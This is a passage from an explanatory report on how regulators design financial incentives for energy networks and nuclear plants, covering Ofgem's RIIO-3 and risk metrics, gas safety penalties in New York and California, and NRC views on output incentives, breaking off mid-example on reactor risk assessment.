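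The assessment has three stages. A company loses 20 basis points if its plan lacks the minimum information. It can gain up to 40 or lose up to 20 on the efficiency and justification of its costs. The quality of the plan is worth up to 20 either way, of which 7 depend on clarity and 13 on the company's commitments. The maximum reward and the maximum penalty are therefore both 60 basis points. The actual results for RIIO-3 were much smaller:

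| Company | Sector | Basis points | Value over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish Power Transmission | Electricity transmission | 11.8 | £12.5m |
| Cadent | Gas distribution | 10.6 | £26.1m |
| National Gas | Gas transmission | 6.8 | £9.7m |
| Northern Gas Networks | Gas distribution | 3.4 | £2.0m |
| Scottish Hydro Electric Transmission | Electricity transmission | 2.6 | £4.9m |
| National Grid Electricity Transmission | Electricity transmission | 0.2 | £0.7m |
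| Wales & West Utilities | Gas distribution | −8.3 | −£4.9m |
| SGN | Gas distribution | −11.6 | −£16.8m |

In the draft, Ofgem awarded Northern Gas Networks 37.3 basis points for the costs it compares between companies. It changed this to a penalty of 0.4 basis points after receiving new cost data and correcting an error in its model of gas distribution costs, although the company's plan had not become worse. A reward for beating a benchmark is only as reliable as the benchmark, and Ofgem had to change this one substantially within five months, despite having several comparable networks and decades of experience.

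Northern Gas Networks argued that the incentive paid too much attention to ambitious forecasts and too little to whether a company had kept its earlier promises. It also called the quality assessment inconsistent. Ofgem answered that it had checked the scores for consistency, and that changing the design after companies had submitted their plans could not affect their behaviour. The second answer is correct, but the same reasoning counts against Ofgem, which published the relative weights of some commitments only in the draft decisions, too late to influence the plans.

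### How much return is at stake

The finance annex to Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations* (2025) sets the allowed return on equity at 5.70% for electricity transmission and 6.12% for gas. It assumes that lenders supply 55% of the capital in electricity transmission and 60% in gas. Combining equity with debt gives an average of 5.62% for electricity transmission and 5.24% for gas. (The overview document has slightly different combined figures, 5.64% and 5.18%.)

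These returns are what shareholders can expect if the company performs as Ofgem assumed. Spending less than the allowance or beating output targets adds to the return, and doing badly reduces it. Ofgem calls the result the return on regulated equity. Based on the business plan results, one percentage point of that return is worth about £49 million a year to Cadent and about £29 million a year to National Gas.

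Ofgem broadly kept RIIO-2's incentive packages for the gas companies, so that investors would know what to expect. It strengthened the incentives in electricity transmission, where companies can earn more for delivering new capacity on time. Late lines are expensive because customers pay generators to switch off when the grid cannot carry their power. Ofgem also kept RIIO-2's "return adjustment mechanisms", which limit unusually large gains and losses.

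### The argument about profits

The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, and Citizens Advice, the statutory representative of energy consumers, criticised the first RIIO price controls for setting easy targets and allowing high returns. The companies replied that service had improved and that they had earned their returns by performing well, as the system intended.

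A company can profit from underspending because Ofgem set its budget too high or because it found a more efficient way to work. Suppose Ofgem allows £100 million for work that any competent company could do for £90 million. With a 39% sharing rate, the company keeps £3.9 million of the £10 million it didn't spend. It would keep the same amount if £100 million was the right budget and it found a new method that cost £90 million. The accounts would show the same underspend in both cases. Looking at the whole sector helps, because if nearly every company does much better than Ofgem expected, Ofgem probably expected too little, though a new technology might have lowered everyone's costs.

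Ofgem responded mainly by changing the next set of controls. RIIO-2 lowered the allowed return on equity and shortened the term from eight years to five, so that an overgenerous budget would do less damage. It also introduced price control deliverables and the return adjustment mechanisms. Ofgem tried to deduct the companies' expected gains in advance by reducing the allowed return by an "outperformance wedge", on the grounds that companies usually beat their targets.

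Nine licence holders sought permission to appeal to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) against RIIO-2 in March 2021, according to the CMA's *Energy licence modification appeals 2021* (2021). The companies overturned the outperformance wedge but not Ofgem's main estimate of the return on equity. SSEN Transmission still called that estimate flawed in Energy Live News' *UK regulator dismisses appeals against Ofgem's RIIO-2 price control* (2021).

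The CMA had indicated that a company would need to identify a "clearly superior" alternative to Ofgem's decision, according to *System re-boot High Court turns up the voltage for UK energy appeals* by Freshfields, a law firm that later represented SSEN Transmission in court. Monckton Chambers' *High Court Upholds CMA Decision on Energy Price Controls* (2026) reports that the High Court dismissed Wales & West Utilities' challenge to the CMA's ruling. Ofgem therefore has considerable room for judgment, which helps when the right return is uncertain but makes its errors harder to correct.

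There is some evidence that the targets became harder. In its appeal against RIIO-3, Cadent described itself as the only company expected to meet all its RIIO-2 outputs. The claim deserves some suspicion because Cadent was describing its own merits in a legal dispute. If it is right, every other company was expected to miss at least one output. That would be evidence that not all the targets were easy, but it wouldn't show whether the misses were costly or whether the spending allowances were still too high.

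No transmission company appealed against RIIO-3, according to GEMA, the authority that governs Ofgem. Five gas distribution licence holders appealed against their budgets. All five argued that the 1% annual efficiency reduction was too demanding, given the slowdown in productivity across the British economy. SGN also objected to the way Ofgem modelled its costs. Citizens Advice (2026) intervened to oppose the appeals, arguing that regulated monopolies should be able to improve faster than companies in competitive markets, so those companies' productivity figures would set too low a standard.

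The CMA provisionally rejected every ground of appeal in its *Summary of provisional determinations* (2026), published on 14 August. It issued its final determinations on 29 October, according to its *Energy licence modification appeals 2026* (2026).

The sums involved help explain why the companies fought over the efficiency reduction. One per cent of gas distribution's £14.8 billion is £148 million, more than four times the net value of all eight business plan awards. A regulator can design its output incentives carefully and still overpay or underpay a company by far more through an error in the basic budget.

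The local electricity networks are next, and Ofgem expects their business plans for the control known as ED3 at the end of 2026. It has said it will continue to reconsider the business plan incentive for future controls.

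## How gas and electricity regulators handle rare accidents

A gas explosion can kill a whole family, but most networks go years without a fatal one. A regulator that paid a company for each year without an explosion would mostly be rewarding luck. Gas and electricity regulators therefore tend to tie money to things they can count or calculate every year, such as the length of old pipe a company replaced, how quickly its engineers reached reported leaks, or how much risk a model estimates its work removed. When an accident happens, the company's penalty usually comes through fines, lawsuits and prosecutions, which are largely separate from its price control.

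### Britain's Network Asset Risk Metric

Ofgem gives network companies money to replace and refurbish old equipment, and it uses the Network Asset Risk Metric (NARM) to judge how much good the work does. The companies' methods differ in detail, but Ofgem's *NARM Handbook* (2025) gives the formula they all start from:

Risk = probability of failure × consequence of failure, in money

The consequence includes lost gas or electricity supplies, deaths and injuries, environmental damage, and the company's own costs. For deaths and injuries, the company estimates how many people would be near the equipment when it failed, and applies standard values such as those in the Green Book, the government's guide to appraising public spending. It then adds up the results in "risk pounds" (R£). An invented gas company might own these two assets:

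| Asset | Chance of failure per year | Cost of a failure | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn valve | 10% | £200,000 | R£20,000 |
| High-pressure pipe near a school | 0.01% | £200 million | R£20,000 |

The two assets have equal scores, although one failure would be a nuisance and the other a disaster. If the company replaces both and cuts each one's probability of failure by 90%, it removes R£36,000 of risk a year.

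The pipe's score is much harder to check. A company with 100 such valves would see about ten failures a year, so it would soon notice if the true rate were five times higher. With 100 such pipes, it would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures in five years. If the true probability were five times higher, the chance would still be 78%. Engineers can pool records from many companies and study smaller defects, but Ofgem could learn very little about the estimate's accuracy from five years without an explosion.

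Between 2021 and 2026, the local gas networks' targets counted only the annual reduction, R£36,000 in this example, so a repair that lasted five years got the same credit as a replacement that lasted forty. The transmission companies' targets added up the reductions over the life of the new equipment. Here that would be about R£1.4 million over forty years, even if the old equipment would not have deteriorated further. Ofgem has adopted the long-term measure for all three sectors from 2026.

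### How risk pounds become money

Ofgem divides a company's budget for this work by the risk it is supposed to remove. A gas company with £100 million to remove R£500 million of risk has a rate of 20p per risk pound (R£). Under the 2021–2026 rules, if it removes only R£450 million and cannot justify the shortfall, it loses £10 million of funding and pays a penalty of 2.5% of that amount, or £250,000. If it can justify the shortfall, it loses the £10 million but avoids the penalty. If it removes R£550 million, it gets another £10 million, provided it can show the extra work was worthwhile.

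Gas has a dead band of 5% and electricity transmission has one of 2%, but these work differently from the dead bands in schemes for power cuts. A gas company that removes R£480 million still loses £4 million, though it doesn't have to explain the shortfall or pay a penalty.

The penalty is so small that the scheme relies almost entirely on taking the money back. This works well if the missing work would have cost the average 20p per risk pound. But suppose the company drops a project that would have cost £15 million and removed R£50 million of risk. It would return £10 million, pay the £250,000 penalty, and share the other £5 million with its customers as an ordinary saving. To prevent this, Ofgem values projects with unusual costs separately and takes back what it allowed for each one.

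Companies can also swap one project for another, since they learn more about their equipment after writing their plans. But if the model overestimates the risk from certain transformers, replacing them will look like the cheapest way to remove risk, and the company may do that work first without anyone intending to cheat. Ofgem limits this problem by setting a separate target for each category of transmission work, such as transformers or underground cables.

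When equipment deteriorates faster than expected through no fault of the company, Ofgem adjusts the company's target so that it doesn't have to make up for the change. Ofgem also adjusts the target when a company corrects mistakes in its records. The handbook's example is a transformer test score of 15 entered as 51. These adjustments are fair to the company, but they mean it can meet its target while the total risk on its network rises.

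None of the formulas for funding and penalties includes the number of accidents. An explosion could lead the company to revise its probabilities, but it wouldn't directly change the payment. The metric also doesn't define what is safe enough. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces safety law separately, and Ofgem bases the risk targets on work that the companies propose.

### Eight years of targets and no payments

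The metric grew out of the Network Output Measures (NOMs), which Ofgem used in its first RIIO controls from 2013 to 2021. Companies could be rewarded with 2.5% of the cost of extra work they justified, or penalised 2.5% of the cost of work they left undone without justification. Ofgem's *RIIO-1 NOMs Closeout* (2022) reports that every company claimed to have beaten its target overall. One of Cadent's four networks was about 3% short of its target, but Cadent as a whole was 1.8% ahead.

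Ofgem proposed a dead band of 5% for transmission and 10% for local gas networks. With those bands, all the gas companies were on target and three electricity transmission companies were above target. Of those three, only SP Transmission was due any money. It was due £15.72 million for its extra work and a reward of £0.39 million.

Northern Gas Networks objected to one of the projects behind this payment, the Inverkip rationalisation scheme. SP Transmission had received money to replace equipment there but saved money by partly decommissioning it instead. Paying for the resulting reduction in risk would have funded the company twice. Ofgem agreed, and its *RIIO-1 Network Output Measures (NOMs) Incentive Mechanism* records that no company gained or lost anything in the final result, published in November 2025.

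So the scheme ran for eight years and took more than four further years to settle, but it transferred no money. The companies may have done all the work because they expected to lose funding otherwise, in which case the scheme succeeded without charging a penalty. But the targets may also have been easy, or the companies may have had enough freedom in their calculations to ensure they met them. The results are consistent with all three explanations.

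The Inverkip dispute also shows how hard it is to turn a model's output into a fair payment. The model may have been right that the risk fell, but customers had already paid for the reduction. Ofgem had provisionally accepted the electricity company's case in full before a gas distributor pointed this out.

The settlement for 2021–2026 has not yet happened. Companies must submit their reports by 31 October 2026. Under its *Proposed Guidance for the NARM RIIO-2 Close-out Methodology* (2026), Ofgem would then check how much risk was removed, review the reasons for any large difference, and calculate the financial adjustment.

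### Why National Grid left the scheme

National Grid Electricity Transmission, which owns the high-voltage network in England and Wales, was one of the three companies that beat their targets for 2013–2021. A month after confirming that result, Ofgem took the company out of the core scheme for 2026–2031.

In its draft decisions, Ofgem had planned to keep National Grid in the scheme but fund less work than it had requested. National Grid disagreed and sent a lot of additional evidence. This raised new doubts, because Ofgem could not clearly follow how the company decided which equipment to work on first or turned data about equipment condition into risk scores. A target based on those scores could have given the company far too much money or far too little.

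Ofgem's engineers reviewed National Grid's proposed work directly and accepted a revised plan in full, with a budget of about £1.9 billion. The money is now tied to price control deliverables, which let Ofgem recover it if the company doesn't do the work. Some deliverables name the specific equipment, others require a set number of similar items, and others combine the two. National Grid must still report its risk data and improve its methods, because Ofgem wants the company back in the scheme at the next review.

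This shows that a company can beat a modelled target even when the regulator doesn't understand the company's model well enough to set the next target. Ofgem responded by going back to counting completed work. The company's earlier success may still have been real, since Ofgem was judging a new plan.

Ofgem's provisional target for Northern Gas Networks is R£3,060 million, more than twice the R£1,410 million total for Cadent's four networks, although Cadent is the largest gas distributor. The companies may be planning different work, but with a gap this large, a risk pound is unlikely to mean the same thing at both. Ofgem is asking for common methods and plans yearly audits of samples of the data. Auditors would check whether staff judge the condition of equipment consistently, whether the company has submitted everything, and whether its inspections are recent enough.

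An energy suppliers' group wanted Ofgem to return to simpler targets for each type of equipment. Ofgem replied that it needs detailed reporting for transparency, accountability and consumer protection, though it will look for ways to reduce the burden. It also decided against adjusting all funding by the number of jobs completed, partly because funding might then no longer reflect risk. But it will use simple formulas for projects that involve one type of equipment, and will assess complicated projects individually, some partway through the five years.

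### Replacing Britain's iron gas mains

Iron gas mains can crack or corrode, letting gas travel through the soil into nearby buildings. In 1999, gas from a corroded main destroyed a house in Larkhall, Scotland, and killed a family of four. In 2002, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) began a programme that gave gas companies 30 years to replace the iron mains within 30 metres of buildings.

HSE relaxed this rule in 2013. Companies still have to replace all the programme's smallest mains, those up to 8 inches across, by 2032. They have to deal with a medium-sized main only if its risk score is above a threshold, and they assess the largest mains case by case.

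HSE therefore decides what work safety requires, and Ofgem decides how much customers should pay for it. This work accounts for a large part of the gas networks' spending. Ofgem's *RIIO 3 Investor Call* (2025) describes the networks' upfront funding as primarily for safety-driven pipe replacement and for keeping the network reliable. Ofgem increased the allowances for compulsory work after HSE changed its policy, but it funds optional replacement only if it would be good value however much people use the gas network in future.

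Ofgem funds the compulsory work mainly by the length of pipe replaced, and takes back the money for any pipe a company doesn't replace. Length is a fairly good proxy because an iron pipe no longer in use cannot leak gas into anyone's house. An inspector can also verify the work without relying on a probability model.

A kilometre of pipe in a quiet street may be much cheaper to replace than one under a busy road, and it may also be less dangerous. A company with a target based only on length would have reason to replace the cheaper pipe first. Separate rates for different sizes of pipe reduce this problem, and HSE's approval of the companies' programmes provides another check. Measuring length also doesn't show the quality of the joints in the new pipe.

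Alongside the replacement programme, gas companies have a licence obligation to respond quickly to leaks. They must reach at least 97% of uncontrolled escapes within one hour of a report and 97% of controlled escapes, where someone has already shut off the gas, within two hours. Response time is easy to measure and matters to the people in the building, but the standard applies only after somebody has noticed the leak.

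### New York's gas safety deductions

New York's Public Service Commission regulates both the prices and the safety of the state's gas companies, whereas Britain divides these jobs between regulators. The commission enforces federal pipeline standards along with its own, and sets additional safety targets in each company's rate plan. A company that misses a target loses revenue through what the commission calls a negative revenue adjustment. Some recent plans also reward particularly good results.

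The commission usually expresses these deductions in basis points of shareholders' return. One basis point is worth $50,000 a year to a company with $500 million of equity, so a 10-point deduction would cost it $500,000. If the company had to spend $2 million on extra repair crews to meet the target, it would save money by missing the target, unless it expected further enforcement.

The leak target typically limits the number of known leaks awaiting repair at the end of the year. This gives the company a reason to repair leaks, but also a reason not to look for them too carefully. The scheme therefore needs rules that require regular leak surveys.

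The commission measures excavation damage by dividing the number of times people hit gas pipes by the number of requests to mark where the pipes are. If excavators hit pipes 200 times and make 100,000 requests, the rate is 2 per 1,000. If they split the same jobs into 125,000 requests, the rate falls to 1.6 per 1,000 even though the number of hits hasn't changed. A company can prevent some damage by marking its pipes accurately, but it cannot control every contractor.

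The usual emergency targets require crews to reach 75% of reported gas odours within 30 minutes, 90% within 45 minutes and 95% within an hour. Companies also lose revenue when state inspectors find violations of the safety code, and they lose more for more dangerous violations. The number of violations found depends partly on how many records and sites the inspectors examine, so a higher count may reflect a more thorough inspection.

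Leak backlogs and rates of excavation damage have fallen considerably since the state began publishing company results in the early 2000s. The deductions probably helped, since they give managers a reason to care about each figure. But companies were also replacing old pipes then, and excavators faced national campaigns and stricter enforcement of the rule to call before digging. It's therefore unclear from the fall alone how much the deductions contributed.

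These measures could miss risks like those behind the March 2014 explosion in East Harlem, which killed eight people and destroyed two buildings. The National Transportation Safety Board traced the leak to a badly fused joint on a plastic pipe, and also blamed a broken sewer that had let the surrounding soil wash away. The joint was only a few years old, so a target for replacing old iron pipe would not have covered it. A resident reported the smell of gas about 25 minutes before the explosion, so a crew could have met the 30-minute target and still arrived too late.

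Consolidated Edison, the gas company, later settled with the commission for about $153 million. The payment came from a separate investigation after people had died, not from the ordinary deductions used to reward or punish the company for routine work.

### California after San Bruno and the wildfires

In September 2010, a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) gas transmission pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. The company's records described the pipe as seamless, but it had a defective welded seam. Any risk model that used those records would have relied on incorrect information about the pipe. The California Public Utilities Commission imposed penalties of $1.6 billion in 2015, and a jury convicted the company of federal crimes the following year.

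The commission also changed how it reviews spending. Before asking for new prices, a large utility now has to identify its main safety risks, estimate their probability and consequences, and compare what different measures would achieve for their cost. Utilities first used a points system, but in 2022 the commission decided to switch to dollars, which makes the method more like Ofgem's. A programme that costs $10 million and reduces the estimated harm by $30 million has a benefit-cost ratio of 3.

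The ratio helps the commission decide what to fund, but it doesn't directly determine a reward. Utilities later report where their safety spending differed from what the commission approved. These reports make it easier to see when a company has cut maintenance, but customers don't automatically get the money back, as they do under Ofgem's deliverables.

Utilities also publish safety performance metrics every year, including serious injuries, fires started by power lines, fallen wires, damage to gas pipes and emergency response times. The companies must disclose which metrics affect executives' pay. Unlike New York's deductions, most metrics carry no automatic financial penalty for the company. Commission staff and the public can use them to spot a decline in safety, although the number of small fires may be a poor guide to the chance that one will reach a town in high winds.

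The new methods were still at an early stage when a worn hook on a PG&E transmission line failed in November 2018 and started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. California courts can hold utilities liable for property damage their equipment causes, even without negligence. PG&E faced tens of billions of dollars in wildfire claims, more than it could simply pay, and filed for bankruptcy in January 2019. Fear of such claims was a much stronger incentive than any performance metric, but it had not prevented the fire.

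The legislature responded in July 2019 with AB 1054, which created a fund of about $21 billion to pay future wildfire claims. A utility can get a yearly safety certificate if it meets conditions such as having an approved wildfire plan and a safety committee on its board. If a certified utility's equipment starts a fire, the commission presumes that the utility acted reasonably unless someone raises serious doubt. If the commission finds that the utility acted unreasonably, the law normally limits how much the utility must repay the fund.

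To qualify, the utility must also tie executives' bonuses to measurable safety results. The Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, a state agency, reviews these arrangements each year. Under the law, a pay plan may base all bonuses on safety and cancel them if the company causes a catastrophic wildfire that kills someone. Of the four cases, this comes closest to paying for the absence of accidents, but it is optional, and companies propose their own plans.

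A bonus plan can give safety a large weight and still pay well after a disaster. Suppose an executive could earn a $1 million bonus, with 60% depending on ten equally weighted safety measures and 40% on financial results. If a deadly fire caused the company to miss just one safety measure, the executive would lose $60,000. Under the stricter rule, the executive would lose the full $1 million. But the executive who neglected maintenance might have left years before the fire, and a successor who was repairing the damage would lose the bonus instead.

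Some evidence suggests that fires have become less frequent where utilities changed how they run their lines. PG&E reported about two-thirds fewer ignitions in 2022 on lines where it used more sensitive settings that cut the power almost instantly after a fault. The settings also caused many more power cuts, so a utility with a strict SAIDI target might have hesitated to use them. The drop in ignitions doesn't establish that bonuses led PG&E to change the settings.

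Deadly fires have continued since the law took effect. A tree that fell on a PG&E line started the 2020 Zogg Fire, which killed four people, and the federal government has sued Southern California Edison over the January 2025 Eaton Fire. Because such fires depend heavily on wind and drought, a few years with or without one cannot show whether the pay rules work.

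## Performance incentives at nuclear power plants

A nuclear reactor costs a lot to build and little to run, so an idle one is expensive. When an American utility's reactor shut down in the 1980s, the company bought or generated replacement power and usually recovered the extra cost through a fuel clause, which adjusts customers' prices as fuel costs change. A state commission could refuse to let the utility pass on the cost of an outage caused by bad management, but it had to argue about each outage afterward. Many commissions therefore adopted rules that linked a utility's revenue to how much electricity its reactors produced.

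*Incentive Regulation by State PUCs* (Saltzman, 1984) found performance incentive plans for nuclear plants in eleven states. Saltzman worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency responsible for reactor safety. The NRC tracked the plans because a utility that earned more for running its reactor might keep it running when it should stop for repairs. One of the agency's regular surveys, *Incentive Regulation of Nuclear Power Plants by State Regulators* (Martin, Baker and Olson, 1991), counted 21 programmes covering 60 reactors in 16 states. Eleven of these programmes calculated rewards or penalties from reactor performance using a formula fixed in advance.

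The usual measure was the capacity factor, which is the electricity a reactor produced divided by what it would have produced at full power all year. Even a well-run reactor falls short of 100% in most years, because it has to stop for refuelling.

### New Jersey's target and its cliff

New Jersey's Board of Public Utilities set a target of 70% in 1987 for each company's reactors taken together. It revised the scheme in 1990:

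| | 1987 rules | 1990 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps part of the fuel savings | 20% at 80–90%; 25% above 90% | 30% above 75% |
| Dead band | 60–80% | 65–75% |
| Company bears part of the replacement cost | 20% at 50–60%; 25% at 40–50% | 30% at 55–65%; 40% at 45–55%; 50% at 40–45% |
| Board investigates | Below 40% | Below 40% |
| Payment counted from | The 70% target | The edge of the dead band |

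Suppose a utility owns a single reactor of 1,000 megawatts. One percentage point of capacity factor is 87,600 megawatt-hours a year. If replacement power costs $20 more per megawatt-hour than running the reactor, each lost point costs about $1.75 million.

Under the 1987 rules, the utility paid nothing if the reactor's annual capacity factor was 60%. At 59.9%, it had to bear 20% of the replacement cost for the entire shortfall from the 70% target, or about $3.5 million. The reactor could make up that 0.1-point difference in less than nine hours at full power. If the capacity factor was just above 60% in late December, a manager could have saved the utility about $3.5 million by waiting until January to shut down and inspect a leaking valve.

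The 1990 rules removed this cliff by measuring the shortfall from the edge of the dead band. A utility that missed the edge by a tenth of a point would pay about $53,000. The penalty for poor performance stayed the same or rose slightly. At 54%, the utility would pay 30% of the cost of the first ten points below the dead band and 40% of the cost of the eleventh, or about $6 million, compared with $5.6 million under the old rules.

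Public Service Electric and Gas paid penalties of $19.6 million for 1987, when its reactors' average capacity factor was 54.8%, and $22.5 million for 1988, when it was 49%. The company owned 42.5% of the two Peach Bottom reactors, which the NRC ordered shut down in March 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty. Some of the penalties were therefore probably for output lost because of a safety failure, although the scheme was not designed to punish safety failures.

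### How utilities responded

New Jersey's utilities told the board in 1989 that the scheme had not appreciably changed how they managed their reactors and had not harmed safety. If it had not changed their management, the lack of harm is unsurprising, but customers were then getting little for the rewards they might have to pay. The utilities also had a reason to play down any effect on safety, because reporting one would have meant admitting that they had let money influence safety.

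Arkansas Power and Light faced a harsher scheme. At first it had to pay the full cost of replacement fuel for each period of 30 consecutive days that a reactor was out of service for any reason other than refuelling. Its penalties totalled about $130 million between 1980 and 1987. The company said it weighed operating decisions carefully so that the money would not obscure safety concerns, which suggests that managers noticed the pressure.

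Managers in California may have worked towards a threshold. Southern California Edison paid no penalty at its San Onofre reactors if the capacity factor over a fuel cycle, about 18 months, was at least 55%. Of the eight results that Martin, Baker and Olson list for San Onofre, four were between 55% and 57%, and another was 54.6%. We would expect this pattern if the company pushed a struggling reactor just far enough to avoid the penalty, since extra output within the dead band earned nothing. But there are only eight results, and three of the four came from the first two fuel cycles of new reactors, which often run poorly at first. Edison said that it did not tailor operations at the site to the target.

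PG&E accepted a much stronger incentive at its Diablo Canyon plant. From July 1988, the plant earned a set price for each kilowatt-hour it generated, under a settlement meant to last 28 years, and PG&E bore the cost of breakdowns and long outages. PG&E reported that it gave preventive maintenance and spare parts a higher priority, and that the plant's operating and maintenance budgets rose by 20–25%. The length of the settlement gave PG&E good reason to maintain the plant, because it could expect to bear the costs of neglect for decades. But PG&E wanted to keep the deal, so it also had a reason to describe the effects favorably.

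### Paying for safety ratings

If paying for output might harm safety, an obvious answer is to pay for safety too. The NRC already graded plants under its Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP), in which a lower score was better.

Massachusetts used these grades in a 1989 settlement with Boston Edison, whose Pilgrim reactor had been out of service for 33 months. The company would lose $1 million for each point of capacity factor below 60% and gain $1 million for each point above 76%. It would also lose $500,000 for each tenth of a point that its average SALP score was worse than 1.8, and gain the same amount for each tenth better than 1.6. Smaller sums depended on five other indicators: automatic emergency shutdowns, safety system failures, safety system activations, workers' radiation exposure and the maintenance backlog.

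Most of the money at risk still depended on output. Boston Edison could lose at most $39 million in a year, of which $30 million depended on the capacity factor. A ten-point drop in the capacity factor would cost the company $10 million, while a SALP score of 2.0 would cost it $1 million.

New York had already proposed basing incentives on SALP grades and the NRC's enforcement record, with cash bonuses for employees at plants that did well. In a letter (NRC 1987), the agency's chairman, Lando Zech, did not object in principle to financial incentives for better plant management. But he objected to this use of SALP, which existed mainly to help the NRC decide where to send inspectors and graded different areas at different plants. He feared that payments would shift attention from the problems described in each report to the grades.

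Zech also worried that employees would be less open with inspectors. Plant staff often reported problems that a routine inspection might have missed, and someone who expected to lose a bonus by speaking up would have a reason to keep quiet. This objection is more serious than the imprecision of the grades, because a better grading system would not remove it. New York withdrew the proposal.

In an answer to Congress, Carr (1990), who succeeded Zech as NRC chairman, wrote that financial incentives should give "equal weight to safety as to production" and that states should not use the NRC's SALP evaluations or performance indicators to set them. A state commission that followed both pieces of advice would have had to find its own measure of reactor safety, even though federal law reserves the regulation of nuclear safety for the NRC.

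### The NRC's policy statement of 1991

The NRC decided to publish its views on which incentives were dangerous. Chilk (1990), in *Policy Statement on Economic Performance Incentive Regulation and Associated Monitoring Activities*, recorded that all the commissioners had approved a draft for public comment, although Carr thought a statement unnecessary at the time. The final version followed in July 1991. In *Possible Safety Impacts of Economic Performance Incentives* (1991), the text staff had submitted for approval that May, the NRC judged that incentive plans had so far affected reactor safety only slightly, but worried that a utility might hurry work, take short cuts or delay a shutdown to meet a target.

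The first feature it criticised was a sharp threshold, where a utility that narrowly misses its target must bear much or all of the replacement cost. The NRC recommended a reasonably broad "null zone", its term for a dead band. New Jersey's experience suggests that a dead band is not enough, since the state's 1987 scheme had one 20 points wide with a sharp threshold at each end. A dead band moves the threshold away from typical performance, but payments also have to start small at the edge of the band.

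The second was measurement over a short period. Moving a two-week repair from December to January raises this year's capacity factor by almost four percentage points and lowers next year's by the same amount. If next year's result will be inside the dead band anyway, the utility keeps this year's gain without a penalty next year. The NRC suggested a rolling average over three or four years, which cuts the immediate gain to about a third or a quarter and makes it more likely that neglected equipment will fail within the averaging period.

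The NRC also repeated its objection to payments based on SALP, because they could lead a utility to choose the repairs that raised its score soonest over those that did most for long-term safety. It extended the warning to other performance indicators, which were useful for deciding where to look more closely but which a manager might be able to improve without fixing the underlying problem.

It also suggested considering features such as targets based on the industry average and letting a utility save credit from good years to offset bad ones. Averaging performance over several reactors could also help, presumably because one reactor's shutdown would affect the average less.

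The NRC received 37 comments on the draft. Fourteen came from state commissions, most of which said that rational incentive programmes did not harm safety. NARUC (1990), from the state regulators' national association, found "no obvious or necessary incompatibility" between economic efficiency and safe operation. The two often go together, because a badly maintained reactor is often both unsafe and unprofitable. The dispute was over the times when they conflict, as they can in the last week of December.

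The industry took the danger more seriously. NUMARC (1990), written for an association of all the country's nuclear utilities, warned that tying money to an indicator could affect the decisions of staff who could influence it. Like the NRC, it asked for graduated payments, a dead band and attention to long-term trends. Other comments from utilities went further, asking the NRC to discourage incentives without evidence that they promoted safety. Some commenters also wanted regulators not to use a company's own investigations of its failures as grounds for refusing to reimburse costs, presumably because staff would then be less candid in them. The utilities would have benefited financially from weaker penalties, but their point about candour could still be right, and Zech had made much the same one.

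In FERC (1990), the acting head of electric power regulation at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supported long-term measurement. He corrected the NRC's suggestion that his agency ran an incentive programme, explaining that it considered proposals case by case, mostly where wholesale prices were involved. The NRC could intervene in a case if it thought the proposal was unsafe.

The policy statement did not ban anything, and the NRC accepted that economic regulators should design the incentives. It refused requests to define precisely what counted as a short period. It planned to ask utilities to report new schemes and the money they gained or lost, and to survey state regulators every year. A later survey, Pacific Northwest Laboratory's *Incentive regulation of investor-owned nuclear power plants by public utility regulators*, still gave possible harm to safety as the reason for the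 NRC's interest.

### Safety after reactors entered competitive markets

Starting in the late 1990s, many states stopped regulating the price of electricity generation, and about half of the country's commercial reactors passed from regulated utilities to companies that sold power at market prices. Such a company loses the full market price of every megawatt-hour it fails to produce, so it has a much stronger incentive to keep its reactors running than a utility under a scheme that makes it bear 20% or 30% of the cost of replacement power.

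Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used these sales to test whether stronger incentives to produce had harmed safety, and found that safety improved. Hausman used difference-in-differences, which compares the change at sold plants with the change at unsold plants over the same period. For example, if unplanned events fell from 2 to 1 a year at sold plants and from 2 to 1.5 at unsold plants, the estimated effect of the sale would be a reduction of 0.5 events a year.

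An earlier version of the study, in Hausman (2013), in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, gives these estimates:

| Measure | Estimated change after sale |
|---|---|
| Unplanned power changes | −17% |
| Fires | −46% |
| Serious enforcement actions by the NRC | −35% |
| Total radiation exposure of workers | −25% |
| Average radiation exposure per worker | −18% |

The first three estimates are imprecise, but the data rule out even a moderate increase in the number of events. The sold plants also ran more of the time, which gave them more opportunities for something to go wrong. Per unit of electricity generated, the reductions were larger, and those in unplanned power changes and enforcement actions were statistically significant. Before the sales, these plants had safety records similar to those of the other plants, so buyers probably did not simply choose the safest ones.

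The result is strong evidence against the simple view that a company paid for output will neglect safety. An unplanned shutdown is expensive for the owner, who therefore has reason to prevent the faults that cause one. But the sales also brought in new managers and put more reactors under the same companies, and the estimates don't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the incentive. Market pricing also involves no sudden change in payment at 60%, so the study provides little evidence about schemes like New Jersey's first one.

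The incentive to maintain a reactor also depends on how long the owner expects to run it. An owner who expects to close a reactor in three years gains less from maintenance that would prevent failures after that. In a summary of the work for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) noted that the American fleet was ageing and that some plants might struggle to stay profitable.

All five measures also record fairly common events. Hausman acknowledged that the risk of a catastrophe, probably the largest social cost of nuclear power, cannot be observed directly. A company could get better at preventing faults that stop a reactor for a week while neglecting backup equipment it needs once in thirty years. The NRC therefore has to estimate the risk of a catastrophe in other ways.

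### Calculating the chance of a meltdown

Probabilistic risk assessment breaks a severe accident into smaller failures that engineers have seen often enough to count. An analyst starts with an initiating event, such as a power cut, and draws a tree of what could happen next, depending on whether each safety system works. For each system, the analyst draws a second diagram of how valve failures, pump failures or operator errors could disable it. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the chance of that sequence, and adding up the branches that end in damage to the reactor core gives the core damage frequency. Ofgem's risk metric for pipes and transformers uses the same basic idea of multiplying probability by consequence.

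A simplified reactor shows the arithmetic. It still needs electricity for cooling after it shuts down, and it has two emergency diesel generators for when the outside supply fails:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Outside power fails | 4% a year |
| First generator fails | 5% |
| Second generator fails | 5% |
| Last backup fails before power returns | 10% |

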